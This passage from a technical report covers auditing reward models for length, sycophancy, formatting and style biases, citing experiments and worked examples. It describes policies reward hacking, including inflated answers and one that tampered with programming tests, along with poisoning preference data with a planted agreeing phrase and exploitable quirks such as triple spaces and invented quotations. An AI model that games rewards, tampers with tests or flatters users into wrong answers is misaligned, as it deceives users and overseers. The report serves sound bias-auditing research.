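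When the original answer is long, shortening it removes content that the rewriter can't restore, so the rewriter adds padding instead. For example, an answer about leaving the website Digg came back with the remark that "it was quite a journey". For long originals like this one, the double rewrite compares a short version with a padded one, but for short originals, the longer version may contain real additions. The double rewrite's overall average therefore mixes two comparisons that the three-version design separates.

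Facts that appear only in the longer rewrite would make the effect of length look too big, and a small difference in word count would make it look too small. Eight answers are too few to show which error is larger in the full data. The finding that group averages exaggerate length bias is well supported, but it is less certain that the remaining effect is as small as the double rewrite suggests.

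### Long right answers against short wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by using questions with checkable answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171.1 words and the incorrect ones 183.9. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two or three times as long with the same answer, and these rewrites averaged 477.3 words.

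Five reward models scored the two correct versions and the incorrect one, and the audit measured how often each correct version scored higher than the incorrect version. If verbosity doesn't affect a model's scores, the two rates should be equal. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between reward and length in other data.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within prompts |
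|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.61 | +0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | +0.37 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa, a model from 2023, couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct one when that solution was made 300 words longer. The four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, preferred the wrong solution in 18.8% of pairs when the correct one was concise and in 43.8% when it was verbose. Developers trained these newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

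Some of the decline could have causes other than length. The instruction asked for more explanation and context, so the verbose solutions are not pure padding. A small language model that triples the length of a solution may also introduce errors or make it less clear. There was only one rewrite, so any such damage counts as an effect of verbosity. A verbose version of the wrong answer would have shown whether the rewriting lowered the scores of right and wrong solutions alike.

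Accuracy depends on the spread of scores as well as their average. If the correct answer's lead over the incorrect one is normally distributed, verbosity could have caused the three Skywork models' declines without changing the average lead, by making the leads vary 1.5 to 1.9 times as much. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the spread would have to grow almost sixfold, so a real penalty is much more likely. Spread can't explain DeBERTa's result, because its accuracy started at 50% and extra spread would have left it there.

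Fein and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activations over verbose solutions and over concise ones, took the difference as a direction for verbosity, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the newer models' accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a percentage point. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that it had scored well on them only because it favored verbosity. The direction also includes anything else the rewriter habitually changed, so these results don't prove that length itself was responsible.

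An auditor could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the table's first set of correlations, which pools responses to many prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2. All five are positive, even for the models that gave verbose solutions lower scores. The second set compares 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and its correlations are much closer to zero. On the AlpacaEval responses alone, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 across prompts and 0.10 within them. Prompts that call for long answers may simply receive higher scores, which would not affect best-of-n because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

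### Length bias in current reward models

Across these experiments, reward models differ in whether they favour length. DeBERTa clearly does, and the scores given by the reward models of 2023 rose steeply with length. Among newer models, the direction of the effect depends on the task and on what the extra words contain. The four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on everyday questions mildly favoured longer answers, but people did not. The later-generation Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long maths solutions but still scored longer answers to AlpacaEval prompts slightly higher.

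Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used the average score of two of those Skywork models as the standard of true quality in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a study of reward hacking. In pairs of responses from small language models, the shorter response won 55.6% of the time. They trained smaller reward models on these preferences, then trained policies on those reward models. One policy's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, length was associated with 14% to 30% of the extra reward that the Skywork models did not support. That estimate is a correlation and overlaps with formatting, but it suggests that a reward model can come to favour longer answers from a policy even when its training labels slightly favour shorter ones.

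Other recent correlations are harder to interpret. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between length and score for its base reward model, with nothing held constant. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), all the reward models favoured the longer candidate on questions about utilitarianism, and each extra token raised the log-odds by 0.07 to 0.14. At the upper end of that range, ten more tokens multiply the odds by about four. Yet the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within three percentage points of their raw accuracy, so the preference had little effect on accuracy.

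An auditor therefore can't assume that a current reward model favours length or that it penalises it, and a developer who applies a standard length correction may strengthen an existing penalty. The auditor has to test padded and informative versions of the same answers, separately for each kind of task the model will score. In ordinary use the effect may be small. When Fein and colleagues had the reward models pick the best of 64 maths solutions, removing the verbosity direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the four newer models' accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

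## Auditing for flattery and agreement

Auditors use the word sycophancy for three behaviours: praising the user, agreeing with the user's opinion, and endorsing a wrong answer because the user suggested it. A reward model can favour one of these and not the others, so an auditor needs separate pairs for each.

Most current tests derive from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked language models to comment on a text that the user claimed to like or dislike, challenged correct answers to see whether the models would drop them, and added a user's suggested answer to factual questions. They found that preference models often favoured responses that agreed with the user over correct ones. These tasks vary what the user believes, so they test for agreement and wrong answers better than for compliments.

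### Praise and what comes with it

A compliment at the start of a response does not change its claims, but it adds words, delays the answer and warms the tone. The auditor can separate these effects by writing several openings of equal length.

| Opening | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| "Here is some information about the topic that you raised." | 1.7 |
| "Hello, and I hope you are having a lovely day." | 1.9 |
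| "That is a thoughtful question, and you put it well." | 2.2 |

In this invented example, an auditor who compared only the first and last versions would report that praise raises the reward by 0.2. The other openings show that ten extra words lower the reward by 0.3, while friendliness raises it by 0.2 and the praise itself by 0.3.

Some compliments can be true or false, such as "this is well argued" in response to a user's essay, and a reward model should treat the two cases differently. The auditor can attach the same compliment to feedback on a strong essay and on a weak one, then check whether the compliment adds less to the reward for the weak one.

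Very small tests of sycophancy can produce large effect sizes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a sycophancy check that uses only two pairs. It gave effect sizes of −5.82 for a Skywork model and −11.92 for ArmoRM, which would mean that both strongly penalise sycophancy. But with two pairs, the effect size can be large just because the two reward differences happen to be close together. If they are −1.0 and −1.2, for example, their average divided by their standard deviation is −7.8. A sign-flip test on two pairs can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.25. The library's documentation describes the pair counts as deliberately small and recommends larger sets for any serious claim.

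### Planting an agreeable phrase

Two studies planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in training data to see whether a reward model would learn to favour it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added it to part of a public preference dataset and varied how often it appeared on the preferred response instead of the rejected one. After training, they measured how often the model ranked the better response first, both on unaltered test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. The table gives their results for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on data that was 80% altered.

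| Share of planted phrases on the preferred response | Accuracy, unaltered pairs | Accuracy, phrase on the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |

The model learned to reward or penalise the phrase according to whether it had usually appeared on preferred responses. With only 20% of the data altered and 70% of the phrases on preferred responses, the drop in accuracy shrank from 6.7 points to 2.1. Li and colleagues' debiasing method reduced the 6.7-point drop to 1.0.

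The top row shows a weakness of this kind of test. Accuracy rose to 90.7% because the phrase had become a marker of bad responses and the test added it to every bad response, not because the model had become better at judging responses. Scoring the same response with and without the phrase would measure the phrase's effect directly.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, used factual questions in which the user proposes an answer but admits to being unsure. They added a phrase agreeing with the user to the preferred, correct response 80% of the time when the user was right, and to the rejected, incorrect response 20% of the time when the user was wrong. The phrase was therefore always consistent with the answer that followed it, and it was also evidence of correctness because it appeared more often on correct answers. When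 they weakened this link in the test questions, a simple reward model trained on the data had a worst accuracy of 47%, compared with 49% for random scores and 63% for their own method.

A model trained this way uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, which is similar to statistical discrimination. These experiments show how easily a reward model can learn to do this, but not how strongly the models that developers actually use favour agreement.

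### Crossing agreement with correctness

Agreement is harder to edit than praise because making a response agree with the user instead of disagreeing changes what it claims, and often whether it is true. Telling the rewriter to keep the content fixed cannot prevent this. The auditor can avoid the problem by leaving the responses alone and changing the belief the user states in the prompt.

For each question, the auditor writes one prompt in which the user suggests the right answer and one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The reward model then scores the same right reply and the same wrong reply after both prompts. The scores might look like this:

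| | Right reply | Wrong reply | Lead of the right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests the right answer | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| User suggests the wrong answer | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

When the user is right, the right reply has two advantages, because it is correct and it agrees with the user. When the user is wrong, the right reply is still correct, but the wrong reply is the one that agrees. If correctness adds $c$ to the score and agreement adds $a$, the two leads are

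$$L_{\text{user right}} = c + a = 1.9, \qquad L_{\text{user wrong}} = c - a = 0.7$$

Half their sum gives $c = 1.3$, and half their difference gives $a = 0.6$. The reward model rewards agreement a little less than half as much as it rewards correctness.

The auditor has to subtract one reply's score from the other's within each prompt before comparing the prompts, because Bradley-Terry training lets a reward model add any amount to all the scores for one prompt. In the table, this alone lowers the score of every reply to the mistaken user by 1.6 points. An auditor who compared the right reply across the two prompts would attribute the whole 2.2-point gap to agreement. The same comparison for the wrong reply gives −1.0, which looks like a penalty for agreement. Subtracting within each prompt removes the 1.6 from both results.

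A third prompt, with no suggestion, shows whether right and wrong suggestions have equally large effects. If they do, the right reply should lead by 1.3 on that prompt. If it leads by 1.7 instead, a right suggestion adds only 0.2 to the lead, while a wrong one removes 1.0. The average effect of agreement is still 0.6, but most of it comes from wrong suggestions.

The suggestion also puts one answer's words into the prompt, and a reward model might score a reply higher for repeating them, whether or not the user believes them. To test for this, the auditor can add prompts such as "My brother says it's Canberra, but I don't think so." If the reply "Canberra" still gains reward, the model is at least partly responding to repetition.

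The design also shows when a preference for agreement leads a reward model to favor a wrong reply, which happens only if $a$ is larger than $c$. Of two models with the same preference for agreement, $a = 0.6$, one with $c = 1.3$ will score the right reply higher on a typical question, while one with $c = 0.4$ will score the wrong reply higher. An audit that counts only how often the wrong reply wins therefore measures a model's knowledge of the subject as well as its preference for agreement.

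### Five reward models under a user's suggestion

Fein and colleagues ran this type of experiment on the five reward models they had tested for length. They used questions from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and grade-school maths, and added a sentence such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong option. Each reply was "The answer is" followed by an option, so the replies hardly varied in length or warmth.

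They first scored the options without any suggestion and noted which questions each model got right. The first two columns of results use only questions the model got right. The last column uses questions the model got wrong and shows the average of the rates they report for the four sets.

| Reward model | Abandons a right answer when the user is wrong | Keeps a right answer when the user is right | Adopts a right answer it had missed when the user suggests it |
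|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 47% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 44% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 82% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 39% |

All five models sometimes gave up correct answers, at rates that varied by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B gave up 11.7% of its correct answers in one set of general-knowledge questions and 51.0% in maths.

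DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B abandoned right answers at similar rates, but probably for different reasons. When the user confirmed a right answer, DeBERTa still dropped it about 40% of the time. A preference for agreement could not cause that, so the extra sentence alone seems to disturb its rankings, and some of its 63.3% rate may come from the same instability. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never dropped an answer that the user had confirmed, and it usually adopted right answers it had missed, so it does follow the user. A control edit that adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the prompt would show how much of each rate comes from instability.

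The two larger Skywork models may have low rates because their right answers had larger leads to begin with, rather than because agreement affects their scores less. They are also the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, at 85.4% and 89.4%. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the average leads under right and wrong suggestions would.

### Removing the preference for agreement

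Fein and colleagues also tried the remedy that had worked fairly well for verbosity. This time they removed the direction in each model's internal activations that separated replies agreeing with the user's suggestion from replies that didn't.

The models abandoned fewer right answers in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but in 18 they also adopted fewer of the right answers they had missed. On the reasoning questions, for example, the share of right answers that Skywork-Qwen-8B abandoned fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but the share of missed answers it adopted also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI-Llama-8B did worse in both respects on maths, where the share of right answers it abandoned rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and the share of missed answers it adopted fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

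Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful signals for a single direction to remove the bias. But some of this trade-off is unavoidable with any method. A reward model that completely ignored the user's suggestion would never adopt an answer because the user proposed it, so its rate in the last column would fall to zero. In the crossed design, reducing $a$ shrinks the lead of whichever reply agrees with the user, including when the user is right. The maths result for AllenAI-Llama-8B is a different kind of failure, since removing a pure preference for agreement should not make a model follow wrong suggestions more often.

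### When following the user is reasonable

A user's suggestion is often evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reward model's own assessment gives the first a 60% chance of being right, and people who suggest an answer to such questions are right 80% of the time. If the user suggests the second answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{second is right}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 73\%$$

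so the model should switch. If it had started out 95% sure of the first answer, that answer would still have an 83% chance of being right, and the model should keep it.

This is why Fein and colleagues measured abandonment only on questions that the model had answered correctly by itself. The filter helps, but it keeps questions where the right answer scored only slightly higher than the others. A model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right, and giving up a lucky guess when someone suggests another answer is hardly a fault. This problem is likely to be worst for the weakest models, so DeBERTa's 63.3% may overstate its sycophancy for this reason too.

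Varying the strength of the evidence would make a better test. If a reward model weighs evidence sensibly, a user's opinion should affect its scores more when the user claims relevant expertise than when the user says "I'm really not sure", and less in either case when one answer already has a large lead. If agreement has an equally large effect in all these cases, the model is rewarding agreement for its own sake. If the effect is large only when the initial lead is small and the user seems well informed, removing it could make the reward model less accurate.

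The developer's intended use also matters. During training, the policy may learn to repeat whatever the user suggests without checking it. Even if the suggestion is good evidence about which answer is right, a user who wants to know whether their guess is right gains nothing from a reply that just repeats it.

### Opinions with no right answer

Agreement with an opinion may also be sincere, as when someone praises a poem because it is good. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, therefore judge sycophancy by whether a language model's response differs in substance from fresh responses to versions of the prompt that leave out the user's opinion. They also adapted the feedback task from Sharma and colleagues. Language models rated the same poem, argument or mathematical solution on a five-point scale after the user said they liked it and after the user said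 they disliked it. The average gap between the two ratings measured how much the user's opinion changed the rating.

The crossed design also separates a reward model's preference for agreement from its preference for praise. The auditor writes a favourable review and a critical review of a poem, then has the model score both after "I love this poem" and after "I dislike this poem". If the favourable review leads by 0.9 after the first statement and trails by 0.3 after the second, agreeing with the user raises a review's score by half the difference between 0.9 and −0.3, or 0.6. The average lead, 0.3, is how much the model prefers the favourable review regardless of the user's opinion. Neither calculation requires the auditor to decide whether the poem is good.

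Gaebler and colleagues also found that written principles don't reliably prevent a preference for sycophancy. They gave three language models Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy, and had each model rank candidate responses by it. The same models scored the responses on separate criteria, and the researchers fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum predicted the rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma ranked responses higher for being sycophantic, because those responses may have other appealing traits that the criteria miss. The researchers also made the weight strongly negative and trained policies on the responses that then scored highest. After this training, the gap between ratings of liked and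 disliked texts shrank for all three models, including on types of text left out of training.

### Agreement and length together

In an audit of ordinary responses, agreement can be confounded with length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured the relationship between the two in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model then labelled each response by whether it endorsed the poster's behaviour.

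Endorsing responses were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (interval 108.9 to 140.0) after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. One likely reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than telling them they were right. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, the difference was only 15.0 characters and could have been due to chance. The link between sycophancy and length therefore depends on how the auditor measures sycophancy.

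Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for every hundred characters and its score does not depend on agreement. It would score the endorsing responses about 0.25 lower on average because they are shorter, and an auditor who compared the two groups would report that it penalises sycophancy. Edited pairs tend to have the opposite problem, because a rewriter usually makes a response more flattering by adding words, as in the sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues. In an audit that used such pairs, the same model would appear to reward flattery.

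The overlap also matters when correcting a reward model for length, because correcting one bias can push a policy towards another. In a small training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a policy's responses but had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy dropped a correct answer after the user objected.

Sycophancy may also be linked to exploits that have nothing to do with length. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find flaws in a reward model on programming tasks, where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. The policy's sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although it was not rewarded for agreeing. They also trained a detector to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations, and a detector trained on one kind of exploit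 helped to suppress others. This suggests that different exploits look partly alike inside a reward model, but it is indirect evidence that length and agreement exploits do. The policy could also have learned a general habit of pursuing reward, which would explain the rise in sycophancy even if the exploits were not similar.

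## Auditing for formatting and writing style

Formatting is often easier to audit than flattery, because a program can make some of the edits, such as removing bold type, without changing a word. Other features of style are much harder to isolate. For example, an auditor can't make a response sound like a different writer without changing most of its sentences.

### From spacing to voice

The table starts with the cleanest edits and ends with the least clean.

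| Feature | How to edit it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | A program adds or removes spaces | Little in prose, but extra spaces can break code or misalign a table |
| Bold text | A program strips the markers; adding bold means choosing which words to stress | Which points stand out; a bold heading becomes an ordinary line |
| Emojis and exclamation marks | A program deletes or replaces them | Warmth of tone |
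| Lists | An editor splits sentences into items and rewords some of them | Links between reasons, such as "because", disappear; every item looks equally important |
| Hedging | A fixed phrase goes before the answer | Length; the answer comes later |
| Jargon | A rewriter replaces terms | Precision, explanations and the knowledge the text assumes |
| Overall voice | A rewriter redoes the whole response | Almost anything, including facts and layout |

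Suppose a response explains that a bridge closed because inspectors found cracks, so buses now take the ring road. In a list, this easily becomes three separate facts whose connections the reader has to work out. To separate the effect of the layout from that of the linking words, the auditor can write both the prose and the list with and without those words. If the prose scores 2.0 with them and 1.7 without, and the list scores 2.6 with them and 2.3 without, then the list layout raises the score by 0.6 and removing the linking words lowers it by 0.3. An auditor who compared only the original prose with the list without linking words would report that the list layout raises the score by 0.3.

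Small changes in wording can also change a claim. He and colleagues give sample edits of the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Their polished version, "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", is about 50% longer and arguably less certain. Another version, meant to illustrate quantified uncertainty, adds that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate. The user's question doesn't contain this figure, so a reward model that scored this version higher might be responding to an invented fact.

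### Bold, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected seven language models' responses to chatbot arena prompts. For each format, they made 200 pairs by taking responses that contained the format and removing it. The table gives the win rate of the version with the format, counting ties as half a win.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
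|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic, as a judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| NCSOFT's revision of FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

Responses with bold text win in nearly every case, but because the pairs are so closely matched, even a tiny bonus for bold could produce such high win rates. Zhang and colleagues also describe FsfairX as having no bias towards emojis, but it has a strong bias against them.

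NCSOFT's revision did not target these formats, and the preference for bold shrank while the preference for lists grew. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) also had mixed results when they corrected five style biases at once in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, and they suspect the corrections interfered with one another.

In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose structured responses about as often as reward models did, so a preference for lists isn't always a fault. But Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can acquire such a preference from very little data. They deleted every training comparison that contained bold text or a list, then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except for the format, with the formatted one marked as preferred.

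| Added pairs, as a share of the training data | Win rate for lists | Win rate for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 comparisons, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Instilling a format bias with so few pairs is probably harder with ordinary data. The pairs added in this experiment differed only in format, so the model could fit them only by learning to reward the format, and no other pairs taught it the opposite. Even so, a developer can't assume that a format is harmless just because it is rare in the training data.

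Deleting the formatted examples didn't work well either. The model trained without them still slightly favoured bold, and in a later experiment, deleting such examples removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success training a reward model with two outputs, one of which absorbed the effect of format, and then discarding that output. Win rates fell from 89.0% to 50.5% for bold and from 92.5% to 53.0% for lists, with little loss of accuracy.

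They also trained policies on the biased reward models. Policies that kept writing new responses for the reward model to score during training came to use bold and lists more than a policy trained once on a fixed set of scored responses. After 20,000 prompts, they used these formats about as much as the other policy did after 60,000.

### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested hedging on the same five reward models and four question sets that they had used for agreement with the user. Each reply began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the replies in this order:

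$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which breaks the last part of this rule. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

The hedge also adds seven words and delays the answer. A control opening of the same length that expresses no doubt, such as "Going by the question you asked me, the answer is", would show how much of the drop comes from the extra words. As with agreement, the drop depends on the size of the right answer's initial lead.

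Scores for all four replies allow a more direct test:

$$\big[r(\text{right, hedged}) - r(\text{right})\big] - \big[r(\text{wrong, hedged}) - r(\text{wrong})\big]$$

If a reward model penalizes all hedging equally, adding a hedge lowers the scores of the right and wrong answers by the same amount, so subtracting the wrong answer's change from the right answer's gives zero. Under Fein and colleagues' ranking, a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise that of a wrong one, which makes the difference negative. Any effect of the extra words cancels if it is the same for both answers.

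Fein and colleagues then removed the direction for hedging from each model's activations, as they had done for verbosity and agreement. Afterwards, every model scored direct answers higher on questions it had originally got right and hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. The models therefore had some information about their own reliability that a general bias against hedging had masked.

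A second test shows that removing too much can destroy this information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checked whether the label a model scored highest matched its accuracy. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Only a weaker correction left the Llama model's correlation intact.

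### The style of a particular language model

A reward model may also favour the way a particular language model writes, perhaps because that model produced much of its training data. Fein and colleagues looked for this in 4,800 existing responses by 24 language models. They used ten language models to measure how typical each response was of each one's writing:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

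Here $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability that language model $m$ gives to response $y$, divided by the response's length in bytes. Subtracting the median for the other nine models removes the predictability common to all ten. A high value therefore means the text is more typical of model $m$ than of the others.

The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in size, depending on the reward model. But for every reward model, the correlation was 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some individual language models. By a rough calculation, the measure accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the responses in those cases.

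These correlations have the same weakness as the naive estimator, because responses typical of a good language model may deserve higher scores. The researchers also pooled responses to different prompts, so differences between prompts may contribute to the correlations. Their data included two responses to each prompt, so correlating the differences within each pair would remove this second problem.

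A paired audit of a model's style would be difficult because no single phrase defines that style. To make a response sound like Qwen, the auditor would have to ask Qwen to rewrite it, and Qwen might also change the layout, length and choice of facts. Some of those changes are part of Qwen's style, so the auditor could not clearly separate the target feature from off-target changes. Fein and colleagues likewise describe the signal as entangled with content and dependent on the prompt.

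The double rewrite can't detect a reward model's preference for the rewriter's voice, because both versions come from the same rewriter and have much the same voice, so the preference cancels. An auditor could instead have several language models paraphrase the same response, discard paraphrases that change a fact or the layout, and compare the average score of each model's paraphrases. Differences in these averages could still reflect the models' skill at paraphrasing as well as their voices.

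### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these audits start with a feature that someone already suspected. Wang and colleagues, whose standard for a bias is that the reward model favours a feature and a stronger judge does not, built a search that proposes the features itself. They ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues tested, separately for 20 topics such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories. The search works as follows:

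1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the scored answers and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. After merging duplicates, the search keeps 64.
3. GPT-5-mini adds each feature to a batch of answers, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
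4. The search drops the features that raise the reward least and those the judge likes most, and keeps those with the best combination of high reward and low approval.
5. A language model writes four variations of each remaining feature, and the search returns to step 3.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues reversed the scores, so the language model looked for what answers that appeared to be bad had in common. This encouraged it to suggest undesirable features. Each topic's search ran for five rounds and tested 320 candidates. A single round with the same number of candidates seemed to find fewer and weaker biases, though the researchers ran each version only once.

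Repeated rounds of search led to the discovery of the preference for triple spaces. The search began with typing errors because one of the sampled answers happened to contain one. Typing errors lowered the reward by 0.40. The search then moved on to repeated words, which lowered the reward by 0.76, then to extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91, and finally to triple spaces. On new prompts about politics, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, but the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

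After further checks with three rewriters and a manual review, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. Ten passed the final test on unseen prompts, which required an effect to hold for at least two rewriters. Among those that failed, ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference either way. Long bullets in TikTok ideas also failed. They raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini made the edit, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters. With GPT-5-mini as the only rewriter, this would have appeared to be the largest bias in the study.

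GPT-5-mini produced the largest effect of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates, about twice as many as chance would give. It was the only rewriter used during the search, so the search probably favoured features that its edits happened to make attractive. Anyone running a similar search should confirm the results with a rewriter that wasn't used in it.

### When the named feature stands in for another

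Several of the ten confirmed biases concern content more than style. One is a preference for short, unsourced quotations from named officials. In one sample pair, the assistant originally replied that it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewriter added a denial from an editor called Jane Doe. Adding such quotations raised the reward by 1.10 to 1.29, but the judge preferred the replies with them in only 8% to 18% of pairs.

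Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotations were one case of something broader, so they wrote a new description covering invented details in general. Its effect, the 2.52 points reported earlier, was about twice that of the quotations. They warn that a feature the search identifies may be a special case of a more general bias, or only correlated with the real one, and recommend reading the pairs by hand.

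The same warning applies to their broader description. Invented details are specific as well as false, so a reward model that can't check them may be rewarding their specificity. Adding equally specific but true details to answers about real events would help show whether the model rewards specificity or falsehood.

Another, simpler possibility is that the reward model favours almost any sentence that makes a refusal less curt. In 8 of the 15 published pairs, the original is a short refusal or a statement that the model can't verify something. One of the confirmed biases is for suggesting a mental health professional if the topic is distressing, and in one pair this suggestion more than triples the length of the reply "I can't help with that." A control edit that adds a harmless, unrelated sentence would test this possibility. The triple-space edits don't have this problem because they add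 no words.

He and colleagues provide evidence that plausible descriptions are often wrong. They trained a language model to name the features behind a reward model's preference between two responses, then added each feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Even for their best version, both edits moved the reward in the predicted direction only 48.4% of the time. If each edit independently had a 50% chance of doing so, the figure would be 25%.

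### The same edit on different prompts

Wang and colleagues also tested triple spaces on prompts from all 20 of their topics, with 240 comparisons for each. The table gives some of the results for the same reward model.

| Type of prompt | Effect of triple spaces on reward |
|---|---|
| Seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| Asking about the model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Asking for an opinion on politics | +1.39 |
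| Asking how to do an everyday task | +0.25 |
| High-school maths | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 |

The effect was positive for 13 topics and negative for 7, and averaged only +0.07 over all 20. An auditor who weighted the topics equally would conclude that spacing hardly affects the model's scores, although it affects them a great deal on most topics. An auditor who tested only political questions would report that the model clearly favors extra spaces, which is badly wrong for emails.

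The effect of lists also depends on the prompt. List formatting changed the reward by just 0.02 on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but raised it by 2.30 on 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks. The effect of bold text was also larger on the how-to prompts, at 1.04 compared with 0.39 on the broad mixture. A numbered list is a sensible way to present steps, so the preference may be justified for how-to questions. A developer who penalised lists everywhere could make those answers worse without correcting anything on other prompts.

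An auditor should report a style effect separately for each type of prompt, and should state the mix of prompts behind any overall figure. Results from how-to prompts alone don't show that a reward model favours lists in general. Splitting the results by prompt type also multiplies the number of statistical tests, so the auditor must correct for the additional comparisons.

The type of prompt can be confounded with the kind of text in the response. Wang and colleagues noticed that triple spaces tended to raise the reward when a conversational prompt called for plain text. Spacing can matter in answers to coding questions, and an email has a conventional layout. The auditor could check whether the effect depends on the topic or the kind of text by recording whether each response contains code, a table or only plain paragraphs.
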